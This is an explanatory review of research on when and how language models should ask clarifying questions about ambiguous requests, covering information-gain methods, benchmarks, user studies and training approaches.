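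GPT-4 also wrote the questions, which were of three kinds. Some asked the participant to label an example GPT-4 had invented, such as an article about yoga and mental health. Others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the participant enjoyed reading about health and wellness, or open-ended questions, such as what hobbies the participant had and why. The 388 participants were divided among three domains: which articles they would like to read, when (if ever) it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a program should accept. Some participants wrote a prompt instead of answering questions. In the article domain, others labelled existing articles, which the researchers had selected at random or for variety.

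The model's questions led to better predictions than user-written prompts in 6 of 10 settings, or 7 of 10 on a measure that also rewarded speed. (The paper counts ten settings, although three kinds of question in three domains would make nine.) Yes-or-no questions beat written prompts in every domain. But each combination of method and domain had only 20 to 30 participants. The advantage over other methods was statistically significant in only some comparisons for articles and email addresses, and in none for moral judgments. Participants generally found answering questions at least as easy as writing a prompt, and often easier.

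In the email domain, GPT-4 predicted slightly worse with a user-written prompt than with no information about the user. This may be noise, or people may find it easier to judge a particular address than to state a rule that covers all of them. For example, the participant who wrote that addresses should end in .com or co.uk then accepted one ending in .edu. If GPT-4 had invented a .edu address and asked about it, the question would have exposed the gap in the rule. Questions about invented examples were the only kind that significantly improved predictions in this domain compared with no interaction.

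GPT-4's instructions were simply to ask something informative and easy to answer. Nothing in the procedure compared one possible question with another.

### Measuring what a question is worth

Such a comparison needs a measure of how much a question would reveal. Expected information gain is the average reduction in uncertainty about the intended task. If $H$ is entropy and $\theta$ is the task, a question $q$ with possible answers $a$ has a gain of

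$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(\theta) - \sum_a p(a)\, H(\theta \mid a).$$

The model has to use an average because it doesn't know the answer before it asks. If each task implies exactly one answer, the formula simplifies to the entropy of the answers:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = -\sum_a p(a) \log_2 p(a).$$

A question with $n$ possible answers can yield at most $\log_2 n$ bits of information, a maximum reached when all the answers are equally likely. (Kobalczyk and colleagues give the maximum as proportional to $\log(|H|/n)$, where $|H|$ is the number of solutions, but that is the entropy that remains after the answer.) An ideal yes-or-no question yields one bit and halves the number of candidate tasks.

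The table applies this to the four tasks of the fictional tennis reader: professional news (A), playing advice (B), all tennis writing (C) and all but satire (D). In one column the tasks are equally likely, and in the other they have the probabilities from the group of 100 readers (60%, 20%, 10% and 10%).

| Question | How it divides the tasks | Gain if equally likely | Gain for the 100 readers |
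|---|---|---|---|
| Would you read this match report? | B / A, C, D | 0.81 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Would you read this serve lesson? | A / B, C, D | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Would you read this satire? | C / A, B, D | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Do you want both news and advice? | A, B / C, D | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Which tennis articles do you want? | A / B / C / D | up to 2.00 | up to 1.57 |

When the tasks are equally likely, a question about a single article yields at most 0.81 bits, because every article in the table separates one task from the other three. A question in words can split the four tasks evenly. An open question could identify the task at once, but only if the reader answers completely. If readers with tasks C and D both replied "anything about tennis" because neither thought of satire, the gain would fall to 1.5 bits.

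For the 100 readers, the best yes-or-no question is the one about the serve lesson, even though it divides the tasks unevenly. A recommender that asked about the serve lesson, then the match report, then the satire, stopping once one task remained, would need 1.6 questions on average. Starting with the question about news and advice would always take two.

Like the ambiguity measure discussed earlier, information gain doesn't account for the consequences of an error. If only tasks C and D remain, asking about satire yields a full bit of information, but the answer would rarely matter. Value of information instead measures how much an answer is expected to improve the final result, and by that standard the recommender might do better not to ask.

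### An algorithm for choosing the question

A real request doesn't come with a list of candidate tasks. Kobalczyk and colleagues have the model produce one, on the theory that language models are better at solving problems than at asking about them. Their method repeats these steps:

1. The model writes a number of different solutions that fit the request so far.
2. It writes several possible questions.
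3. It works out how each solution would answer each question.
4. It estimates each question's information gain from the way the answers divide the solutions.
5. It asks the user the question with the highest gain.
6. It adds the user's answer to the request as a new requirement.

If $n_k$ of the $N$ sampled solutions give answer $k$, that answer's share is $n_k/N$, and the estimated gain is the entropy of these shares. The printed algorithm divides by the number of different answers instead of $N$, which must be a misprint because the shares would not add up to 1. For a fixed number of possible answers, the best question splits the solutions most evenly.

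For the request to write a function that searches a list, the paper gives three possible questions along with the four programs described earlier. Asking whether the function should return a position or a true-or-false answer separates one program from the other three, for a gain of 0.81 bits. Asking what to do about repeated items yields 1.5 bits, because two programs return the first position, one returns every position, and one returns "true". Asking what should happen if the item is missing yields the most, 2 bits, because the programs return four different results ("false", an empty value, an error and an empty list) and the answer therefore identifies one program. Few people would guess that this is the most useful question without looking at the programs.

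#### Results on twenty questions

The researchers tested the method on a ten-round version of twenty questions, in which a model had to identify a secret animal. In each round, the method used 20 sampled animals and five possible questions. After the final round, the model ranked ten guesses. It scored 10 if the right animal came first and 0 if the animal was not on the list. The table shows the average scores over 15 animals.

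| How the model chose its question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote one directly | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Wrote five and picked one by its own judgment | 5.1 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| Wrote five and calculated the gain | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.3 |

Calculating which question to ask worked best with all three models, but GPT-4o-mini did almost as well when it chose questions by its own judgment. The method treats the sampled solutions as equally likely, and it depends on checking them against earlier answers. As the requirements accumulated, GPT-3.5 proposed more animals that contradicted those answers, and the method had to filter them out.

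#### Results on code

In the coding experiments, each question was about a test case for the program. One instruction, for example, was to remove from a list all elements that occur more than once. For the list [4, 4, 3, 5, 5], the result could be [3], or [4, 3, 5] if the function should keep one copy of each number. A yes-or-no question is whether a given input should produce a given output, while an open question is what output a given input should produce. The benchmark's reference program answered the questions in place of a user. The table shows the percentage of generated programs that passed the hidden tests before any questions and after four questions, which were either taken directly from the model or selected by information gain.

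| Benchmark and model | Before | Yes-or-no, direct | Yes-or-no, selected | Open, direct | Open, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple problems, GPT-3.5 | 44–47 | 71 | 86 | 76 | 85 |
| Simple problems, GPT-4o-mini | 70–71 | 80 | 82 | 84 | 84 |
| Competition problems, GPT-3.5 | 31–33 | 62 | 71 | 70 | 77 |
| Competition problems, GPT-4o-mini | 35–36 | 63 | 75 | 75 | 87 |

Selection helped most on the competition problems and hardly at all when GPT-4o-mini worked on the simple ones. Open questions were usually more informative, as the theory predicts, but they are harder for a human user, who would have to work out the correct output by hand. The method can penalize harder questions, although the experiments treated all questions as equally hard.

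Some of the improvement comes from removing programs with ordinary bugs rather than from resolving ambiguity, because each answer also gave the model a test that its programs had to pass. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may help even when the instruction is clear. The advantage of selected questions over direct ones is better evidence for the method, because the model received the same number of answers in both cases.

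The method takes a lot of computation. With 20 solutions and five questions, the model must work out 100 answers before posing a question. Code takes less computation because a computer can run the programs to get the answers.

### Questions whose answers reveal little

Choosing the question that splits the candidates most evenly works if each candidate implies a definite answer. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson et al., 2025) shows why it can fail otherwise. Suppose the task is to identify a secret celebrity, and one possible question is whether this person prefers thrash metal to death metal. The model cannot predict the answer, so the question looks informative. But the model could not predict the answer even if it were given the celebrity's name, so the answer would barely narrow down the candidates.

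The full formula for information gain allows for this by subtracting the uncertainty that would remain if the model knew the task:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(a) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(a \mid \theta)\big].$$

In the paper's illustration, the question about metal has an answer entropy of 0.89, but 0.88 would remain if the model knew the celebrity, so the gain is 0.01. Asking whether the person is European has a gain of 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80. The same problem arises with the blurred photograph in active learning, because a model can be unsure of its label whichever task is intended.

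Choudhury and colleagues compared several ways of choosing questions in full-length games of twenty questions, with 100 targets in each category. The table shows how often GPT-4o had identified the target by the end.

| How GPT-4o chose its question | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote one directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Reasoned first, then wrote one | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Most even split | 83% | 63% | 40% |
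| Most uncertain answer | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Full information gain | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Subtracting the second term made the most difference for celebrities and things, perhaps because questions about animals usually have clear answers. The subtraction requires no extra computation, since the method calculates the same probabilities either way. The calculation also seems to matter, because GPT-4o identified only 70% of the animals when it was prompted to pick the most informative of the same possible questions instead.

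Film preferences are closer to the tennis reader's situation. Choudhury and colleagues wrote 200 profiles of people's tastes and had a language model answer five multiple-choice questions as each person would. Choosing the question with the most uncertain answer led to recommendations no better than those from simple prompting. Choosing by full information gain led to somewhat better recommendations, most clearly when the models asking and answering came from different families. The improvement was smaller than in twenty questions. A model also rated the recommendations, so the experiment does not show how satisfied real people would be.

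### Wrong, missing and incomplete answers

Users sometimes give wrong answers or don't know the answer. Kobalczyk and colleagues mention both possibilities but treat them as random noise and leave them out of the method. Wrong answers lose more information, because an "I don't know" at least shows that the question yielded no information. If users reply "I don't know" 10% of the time, regardless of their task, a yes-or-no question that would otherwise yield one bit yields 0.9 bits. If they instead answer wrongly 10% of the time, it yields 0.53 bits.

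A wrong answer does more damage if the model treats every answer as certain, because one mistake then permanently removes the intended task from the candidates. If users are wrong 5% of the time, ten questions will produce at least one wrong answer 40% of the time. The method of Choudhury and colleagues is somewhat more tolerant, because it removes a candidate only if that candidate makes the user's answer sufficiently improbable.

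*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tested a method called REVOIR on simulated users who dismissed one question in five with replies such as "I don't remember exactly." REVOIR's question planning did not account for such replies. With two Llama 3.1 models, it still gave more correct answers than the alternatives in tests where it chose when to stop asking. This is encouraging, but the replies were only unhelpful, and the calculation above suggests that wrong replies would do more harm.

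Users may also leave things out on purpose. *RPS* (2026), which concerns conversations such as legal advice and health interviews, points out that people readily reveal facts that make them look good and tend to withhold those that don't. Asking more questions of the same kind would not correct this bias, because the omissions all favor the user.

### How questions affect the user

A question can influence the answer it gets. "Do you want news or lessons?" omits satire, and some readers who mostly want satire will pick one of the two anyway. The question includes only the candidates the model has generated, so the answer may never reveal that one is missing. An open question avoids this but takes more effort.

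Li and colleagues checked whether their questions had changed people's preferences. For each test case, they compared the share of participants who said yes after answering questions with the share who said yes after writing a prompt, and found no systematic difference. This is only weak evidence that the questions left preferences unchanged, because the groups were small and changes in opposite directions would cancel out. Participants also reported that the questions raised considerations they had not anticipated. Some of them presumably formed an opinion on the spot, much like the practitioners who discovered their grading criteria while grading.

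Answering questions can also make people less careful afterwards. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Everyone saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement in their instructions. Half the participants answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, and the assistant might ask whether the participant wanted to install it themselves. A faulty recommendation could respect that preference but miss the deadline.

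People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations, asked for fewer changes and more often accepted faulty recommendations unchanged. They were especially likely to accept a mistake in the part of the decision the assistant had asked about. Perhaps they assumed that an assistant that had asked about installation must have got it right.

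The study cannot separate the effect of the questions from that of the more personal recommendations that followed. In ordinary use the two come together, so the practical problem is the same either way. Satisfaction is a poor measure of a question's quality, since it rose even though participants were overlooking more errors.

### Training models to ask better questions

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models rarely ask clarifying questions unprompted. When told to ask, they often write poor ones. Calculating information gain improves the questions but makes the user wait. Several recent methods instead train the model to ask good questions directly.

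Training a model to copy examples of good questions may not be enough. On a writing task in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), training on synthetic conversations lowered Qwen-2.5's score from 0.50 to 0.46 and GPT-4o's from 0.51 to 0.47. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different questions and is rewarded for good results, raised Qwen-2.5's score to 0.65. The quality of the conversations may also matter, because a version of GPT-4o trained on real brainstorming and meeting data scored 0.57.

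#### Rewarding expected information gain

In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models to play the game twenty questions, using information gain itself as a reward. The training procedure estimated the gain after each question much as BED-LLM does. It also rewarded correct guesses and penalized every question that did not end the game. The gain is calculated only during training, so the finished model asks questions as quickly as one without this training. In their tests, BED-LLM took 25 to 36 times as long.

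Training more than doubled the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on animals and plants it had not seen before. The 14-billion-parameter model improved by only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. The smaller model also began to guess specific answers earlier, so some of its improvement may come from guessing sooner rather than asking better questions. The researchers have not yet tested the two rewards separately.

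The skill learned from twenty questions showed little sign of carrying over to other subjects. On a simulated medical interview, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% and the larger one's from 54.1% to 54.2%. Identifying an animal and diagnosing a disease both require narrowing down a list, but diagnosis also requires knowing which symptoms distinguish the diseases, which twenty questions doesn't teach.

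#### Rewarding answers that turn out to help

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, present a method called CIGAsk, which waits for the user's reply and rewards the question according to how much the reply helped. It uses training examples with a known correct answer $y^*$. A fixed copy of the model calculates the probability of that answer with and without the user's reply $u$, and the reward is proportional to

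$$\log P(y^* \mid \text{conversation with } u) - \log P(y^* \mid \text{conversation without } u),$$

within set limits. Unlike expected information gain, this needs no list of candidate tasks, but it does need the correct answer, so it works only in training. A separate reward encourages the model to ask when a query is ambiguous and penalizes it for asking when the query is clear.

In one example, a user asked for the amount of an operating loss carryforward, and the table had figures for 2018 and 2019. A model that had only been prompted to ask recognized that it should, but it replied "Could you provide more context?" instead of asking about the year. The simulated user repeated the request, and the model gave an incorrect total. The trained model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019, and gave the right figure.

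The next table shows what each reward contributed in a test of a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about financial tables. Scores measure overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1.

| Rewards besides the one for a correct answer | Overall score | Score after asking | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87% | 26% |
| Only for asking at the right time | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76% | 17% |
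| Only for helpful replies | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17% | 4% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 9% | 4% |

The reward for helpful replies improved the answers that followed a question, while the other reward mainly made the model ask more often. The full version still asked many unnecessary questions. If 16% of the test queries are ambiguous, as in the dataset overall, about 60% of the model's clarifying questions were about queries that were already clear.

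The researchers used a fixed copy of the model to calculate the reward. When they instead used the model being trained to judge the replies to its own questions, the overall score fell to 0.607. They attribute the drop to the standard of judgment changing as the model learned.

Other methods use similar combinations of rewards. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards the timing and content of questions, and reports that more tasks succeed and conversations are shorter. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trains a model to ask questions about software tasks. A second model first tries to answer each question from the existing context, to detect questions the user has already answered.

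#### Simulated users

Reinforcement learning requires thousands of conversations, so developers usually train against simulated users. In CIGAsk, GPT-4o plays a user who knows exactly what they want and answers cooperatively. Hartmann and colleagues use a model that is given the secret answer and replies only "yes" or "no" until the guess is correct. Neither simulation includes users who are undecided, misunderstand the question or would rather not answer.

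Li, Tamkin and colleagues tried replacing their human participants with GPT-4 playing invented people. It imitated human answers well on questions about articles and email addresses, but not on moral judgments. A model trained on such simulations could learn to ask questions that draw very informative answers from GPT-4 but that many people could not answer.

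## Whether models notice ambiguity and ask

To handle an ambiguous request, a model has to notice that the request fits several tasks, decide to ask instead of guessing, and then use the answer. A failure at any step gives the user the wrong result, but each failure needs a different remedy.

### Detecting ambiguity without asking about it

Language models could detect vague wording to some extent before they could handle it well. In *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024) collected 2,123 pairs of sentences such as "Don't spend too much" and "Don't spend too much cash". They tested whether models assigned a text a higher probability when it correctly labelled the vaguer sentence. Mistral 7B did so 74% of the time and GPT-2 XL 53%, where chance is 50%. But when the models had to interpret the vague sentences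 with no hint that anything was missing, they showed little uncertainty.

*Knowing but Not Showing* found a similar gap between what models recognise and what they do. It tested ten models, the newest of them GPT-4.1, on 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset, 575 of which the dataset's annotators had marked as ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. In one test, the models answered the questions, and another model checked whether each reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. In the other, the models judged whether each question was ambiguous.

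Most of the models recognised 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions when told to judge whether questions were ambiguous. When told to answer the questions, even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt made the models' answers more accurate, but the models asked for clarification even less often.

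The first result may not show that models know when a question is ambiguous. Without passages to consult, several models also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. A model that flagged 70% of ambiguous questions and 60% of clear ones would barely be distinguishing between them. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, recognising about 90% of the clear questions but at most 27% of the ambiguous ones. The wording of each test probably affected the results too, since a model is more likely to say yes when asked whether a question is ambiguous, and more likely to give an answer when asked for one. A reply that named all three actresses would also have counted as a plain answer, although it would have served the user well.

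Herlihy and colleagues noticed the same pattern in GPT-4 in 2024 and suspect that training causes it. A clarifying question helps only in the next turn, which annotators don't see when they compare replies, so a long answer that covers several possibilities looks more helpful to them. Annotators also have to guess what the original user meant. The explanation is plausible, but Herlihy and colleagues did not test it by training a model on whole conversations.

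#### Newer models

Two studies from November 2026 measured more recent models. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 ambiguous requests for facts, database queries and charts, without mentioning that the requests were ambiguous. Both models usually answered straight away. They made about one wrong assumption per conversation and asked almost no unnecessary questions.

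*NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, as agents that manage NFTs (digital tokens that record who owns something). Some instructions left open a decision that only the user could make, such as whether to transfer a token, rent it out or let someone else move it. To pass, the agent had to ask before it changed anything. In the part of the test that the researchers built from scratch, ten models passed at most 30% of these tasks, and the other five passed more.

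These tasks come from one narrow field, so the results may not carry over to other requests. The agents also had to end each task by declaring it complete or impossible, or by asking a question. Having an explicit option to ask, which an ordinary chat doesn't offer, may have helped them.

### Why a model's uncertainty is a poor signal

If a model asks the user for clarification whenever it is unsure, the user won't always be able to help. Developers can estimate how unsure a model is by sampling several answers to the same question and measuring how much they vary. The answers may vary because the question is ambiguous, which the user can clarify, or because the model doesn't know the answer, which the user probably doesn't know either, since they asked.

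Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that the model's answer probabilities alone cannot separate the two. Let $p$ be the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, and let $p^*$ be the true distribution, which is spread over several answers if several are correct. The total uncertainty is

$$\mathrm{CE}(p^*, p) = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p).$$

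The first term on the right is the ambiguity of the question, and the second is the model's ignorance, meaning how far its probabilities are from the true ones. Suppose the model gives two answers 50% each. If both are correct and equally common, $p$ equals $p^*$ and the model's ignorance is zero. If only one is correct, its ignorance is one bit. The model's output is identical in both cases, so no formula applied to that output can distinguish the cases. The same holds for $K$ answers. At least one has a probability of $1/K$ or less, and if it is the only correct answer, the model's ignorance is at least $\log K$.

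The researchers then tested common uncertainty measures on six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They scored each measure by the probability that it correctly ranked two questions by the model's ignorance, so 0.5 is chance. For the base version of Gemma 3 12B, a measure of how much the meaning of sampled answers varies scored 0.91 on trivia questions with one correct answer. On two datasets where questions could have several correct answers, it scored 0.55 and 0.66. Measures based on the models' internal states did little better. The researchers estimated the true distributions from how often facts appear together in Wikipedia.

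The questions in these two datasets were like "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", where heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct and nobody needs to ask what the user meant. So the experiment doesn't directly test the decision to ask. The proof still applies to that decision, because a question with two readings can split a model's answers in the same way. The signal can also miss ambiguity, because a model that always interprets an ambiguous request the same way shows no uncertainty.

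#### What the model knows

Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Is a Clarification?* that ambiguity should be defined relative to a particular model. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. The question has two readings for anyone who knows both films, which they call world ambiguity. A model that knows only the 2016 film has just one answer to give, so the question has no model ambiguity for that model.

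Their method, CircleClar, estimates which answers a model knows. It first has the model list plausible answers several times. For each answer, the model writes a more specific question that should lead to it, such as one that names the 1967 film. The model then answers that question several times, and the method keeps the original answer only if the model reliably gives it again. A made-up answer is less likely to pass this check than one the model knows. If no answers pass, the model should decline to answer. If one passes, the model should give that answer, and if two or more pass, it should ask the user to clarify.

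On 100 carefully checked questions, CircleClar was better than existing measures at predicting whether a model knew more than one valid answer. Most of those measures were close to chance, although they can be good at detecting ambiguity in the question itself. CircleClar's extra steps helped smaller models most. With GPT-5.5, its lists of answers were only slightly more accurate than those from a single request to name every plausible answer (69% versus 68% on a score that penalises missing and wrong answers).

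One drawback of the rule is that a model knowing only the 2016 film will tell someone watching the 1967 one that Scarlett Johansson voiced the snake. Tang and colleagues reply that such a model has no alternative it could act on. That is true of a model working from memory, but an assistant with web search could look up the older film if it knew the film existed. Tang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their method doesn't count readings a model recognises but cannot answer.

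### Finding a hidden task through conversation

Factual questions usually need at most one clarification. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* tested longer conversations in which the user starts out vague and gradually refines what they want. A language model that knew the hidden task played the user. In one case, the task was to buy a toy excavator, and the user opened with "I need something to keep him busy". The assistant could talk for up to 15 turns and decided when to start on the task.

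After each turn, the researchers asked the assistant, in a separate thread, to rank 15 candidate tasks, including the right one. For shopping, the other 14 were similar products from Amazon's search results. For professional work and coding, a language model wrote variations on the original task. The main measure was how often the assistant ranked the right task first when it committed. Random guessing would score about 7%.

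| Model | Shopping | Professional work | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 32% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 40% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 16% | 25% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 54% | 27% | 29% |
| Average of 14 models | 22% | 28% | 32% |

Lack of ability at the tasks themselves cannot explain the shopping results. All 14 models scored between 81% and 88% on the fully specified shopping tasks, but between 8% and 54% at finding out which product the user wanted. The measure is strict, though, because a parent who wants to keep a child busy might be happy with any of several toys among the 15. The researchers also turned the models' reasoning off or to its lowest setting, so the scores may understate what the models can do.

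#### When models stop asking

Each model committed after about the same number of turns regardless of subject. GPT-5.4 averaged one or two turns, the Gemini and Claude models four to six, and Qwen3.5 9B six to nine. GPT-5.4 committed so early that it learned almost nothing from its conversations. In shopping, it was as uncertain about the 15 candidates at the end as at the start.

However, longer conversations did not always lead a model to the right product. Qwen3.5 9B had some of the longest conversations and became much more certain as they went on, but in a sample of about 300 shopping conversations, it was confident in the wrong product 53% of the time and in the right one 11% of the time.

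A second measure combines accuracy with the length of the conversation. If $\hat{r}$ is 1 when the right task is at the top of the list and 0 when it is at the bottom, and $T$ is the number of turns, the score is

$$1.5\,\hat{r} - 0.02\,T.$$

Moving the right task up one place is worth as much as saving about five turns. Many users would probably value their time more than this, which would favour the models that commit early.

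#### People in the assistant's place

The researchers also had 50 people play the assistant for five products. The simulated user began with a much more concrete description than in the tests reported in the table, so the two sets of results are not comparable. The participants picked the right product 48% of the time. Under the same conditions, the median model scored about 25% and the best, GLM-5.1, scored 37%. With so few sessions, people's lead over GLM-5.1 could be chance, but their lead over the median model is less likely to be. For dog treats, however, most of the models almost always picked the right product, while people did so only two-thirds of the time.

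Next, the models guessed the product from conversations that people had conducted. Their median score rose to 49.5%, about the same as the people's own. The models could evidently work out the task from a good conversation, so their weakness was in conducting one.

#### What training gained

Supervised training on the shopping conversations raised Qwen3.5 9B's accuracy from 15% to 20%, and reinforcement learning with the score above as the reward raised it to 24%. Reinforcement learning changed the model's confidence more than its accuracy. The model was confidently wrong 19% of the time, down from 53%, and most of its remaining errors came with high uncertainty. An assistant could treat that uncertainty as a reason to keep asking, which would have been risky with the original model. On the five products that people had also tried, the trained model reached 27.5%, still well below their accuracy.

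All of these scores depend on the simulated user, and the researchers found that changing how its preferences evolved changed the results. Three assistants identified the right product 41% of the time with real people as users and 42% of the time with the simulated user. But the real people were describing products they had already chosen, so the comparison doesn't show whether the simulated user resembles someone who hasn't yet decided.

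### Early assumptions that persist

Even if the user supplies all the missing details, a model may not use them properly. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* tested this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one maths problem, the first message asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60 and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours. The correct answer is five, so the model then has to give up its first solution.

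The study covered 15 models and six kinds of task, including code, database queries and summaries. When the models received the instructions in pieces over several messages, their average performance was 39% lower than with the original instructions. Splitting alone explains little of this drop, since the models kept 95% of their performance when they received all the pieces in one message.

Most of the loss was in reliability. The researchers ran each conversation ten times and compared good runs with bad ones. The good runs were only 16% worse than before, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Models could often still solve the problem, but much less consistently. The researchers attribute this to models proposing full solutions too early, filling the gaps with assumptions and later building on their own wrong answers. Longer replies contained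 more assumptions, which may be why the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

Repeating the details helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% with the original instructions and 91% with the same details split into pieces but sent in a single opening message. It scored 59% when the pieces came one at a time, and 77% when the user also restated them all at the end. So a user who notices a conversation has gone wrong would probably do better to start a new one with all the details than to repeat them in the old one.

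In a follow-up test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had the same trouble when the instruction came in just two parts, so the problem is not limited to requests revealed in many small pieces, which may be rare. An assistant that asks a clarifying question also splits the instruction across two turns, because the user's answer arrives in the second. But it at least avoids committing to a solution in the first.

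Newer models have improved only slightly. In a retest of models from GPT-5 onward, the loss in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's February 2026 news report, *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. Training aimed at the problem seems to achieve more. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a way for models to teach themselves to handle maths problems that arrive in pieces. The method recovered 75 to 100% of the loss, but it made the smallest model worse at ordinary single-message problems. The improvement carried over to other kinds of task with little extra training, which suggests that the models learned a general skill of waiting for the facts and combining them.

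### When a question is worth its cost

None of this means that a model should always ask. A question costs the user time, and the model might have guessed correctly without it. A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let $a$ be the probability that the model's best guess is wrong, $k$ the cost to the user of a wrong guess, and $c$ the cost of answering a question. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

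$$a\,k > c.$$

For the 100 tennis readers, $a$ is 0.4, so the recommender should ask only if a wrong guess causes at least two and a half times as much trouble as a question. If the reader sees the first list of articles and replies "no, I meant lessons", the wrong guess caused about as much trouble as a question would have, and guessing was the better policy. If the recommender would otherwise send the wrong articles every morning for a month, it should ask. The threshold rises if some users ignore the question, doubling to five times as much trouble if half of them do.

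#### What happens when a model asks more

Dutta and colleagues measured this trade-off in GPT-5.4. Their simulated user had a fixed set of preferences and revealed one when the model asked about it. The user told the model to use its best judgment if it asked about anything else, and corrected it if it answered on a wrong assumption. The researchers compared the model's default behaviour with its behaviour when instructed to ask whenever it detected ambiguity, and when given a tuned prompt with more detailed advice on when and how to ask. The table shows averages per conversation. The count of irrelevant questions gives more weight to late ones, and a clean conversation has no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions.

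| Task and prompt | Turns | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Clean conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, default | 1.9 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 32% |
| Facts, told to ask | 4.2 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 25% |
| Facts, tuned prompt | 2.1 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39% |
| Databases, default | 1.8 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 36% |
| Databases, told to ask | 3.3 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 1.64 | 17% |
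| Databases, tuned prompt | 2.0 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 45% |
| Charts, default | 1.8 | 1.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 20% |
| Charts, told to ask | 2.3 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 30% |
| Charts, tuned prompt | 2.1 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 32% |

Instructing the models to ask questions greatly reduced wrong assumptions, but on two of the three tasks it led to so many poor questions that fewer conversations were clean. The accuracy of the final answers fell by about four points on facts and databases and hardly changed on charts.

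However, the design favours guessing. The simulated user immediately spots every wrong assumption and says exactly what was wrong, so a bad guess adds one turn. Even a model that asked one perfect question every time would need two turns, slightly more than GPT-5.4 took by default. A real user who receives a plausible number from the wrong database query may never notice the error, in which case $k$ is much larger.

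The tuned prompt produced the highest share of clean conversations on all three tasks, though never more than 45%. The researchers developed it by looking for recurring mistakes in 600 conversations from the same three sets of tasks, so it might help less with other kinds of request.

#### Learning when to ask

Herlihy and colleagues compare ways of replying by how useful they are and how much effort they require. If a user asks whether their outfit suits an event, a chatbot can answer directly, hedge with a long list of factors, ask up to three questions, or question the user at length about details such as their height and favourite colour. The researchers used reply length as a rough measure of effort, so a short question counted as requiring little effort. When a request was very vague, GPT-4's direct answers were the longest replies because they added explanations and long lists of suggestions.

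They tested these strategies on film recommendations for simulated users with up to four requirements. Starting with a few questions led to better recommendations in the next turn, mainly when the user had mentioned at most one requirement. They then tried two ways of getting GPT-4 to ask only when it was worthwhile.

A fixed prompt that told GPT-4 to consider whether it had enough information barely changed its behaviour. A prompt that told it to ask about important factors the user had not specified, and otherwise to answer directly, worked better. GPT-4 then asked questions when requests were vague and answered when they were complete, although it tended to ask more than three questions about the vaguest requests.

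The second method learns from earlier conversations that users have rated. For a conversation $C$ and a type of reply $\tau$, it estimates the rating $\hat{Q}(C, \tau)$ that the conversation would eventually receive, and picks the type with the highest estimate:

$$\beta(C) = \arg\max_{\tau} \hat{Q}(C, \tau).$$

The chatbot makes the estimate by finding the five most similar earlier requests and averaging how well each type of reply turned out for them. This method did slightly better than the fixed prompt. Its main advantage is that nobody has to decide how heavily to penalize taking up the user's time. If the users of a particular service dislike questions, conversations with questions will get low ratings, and the chatbot will ask fewer of them.

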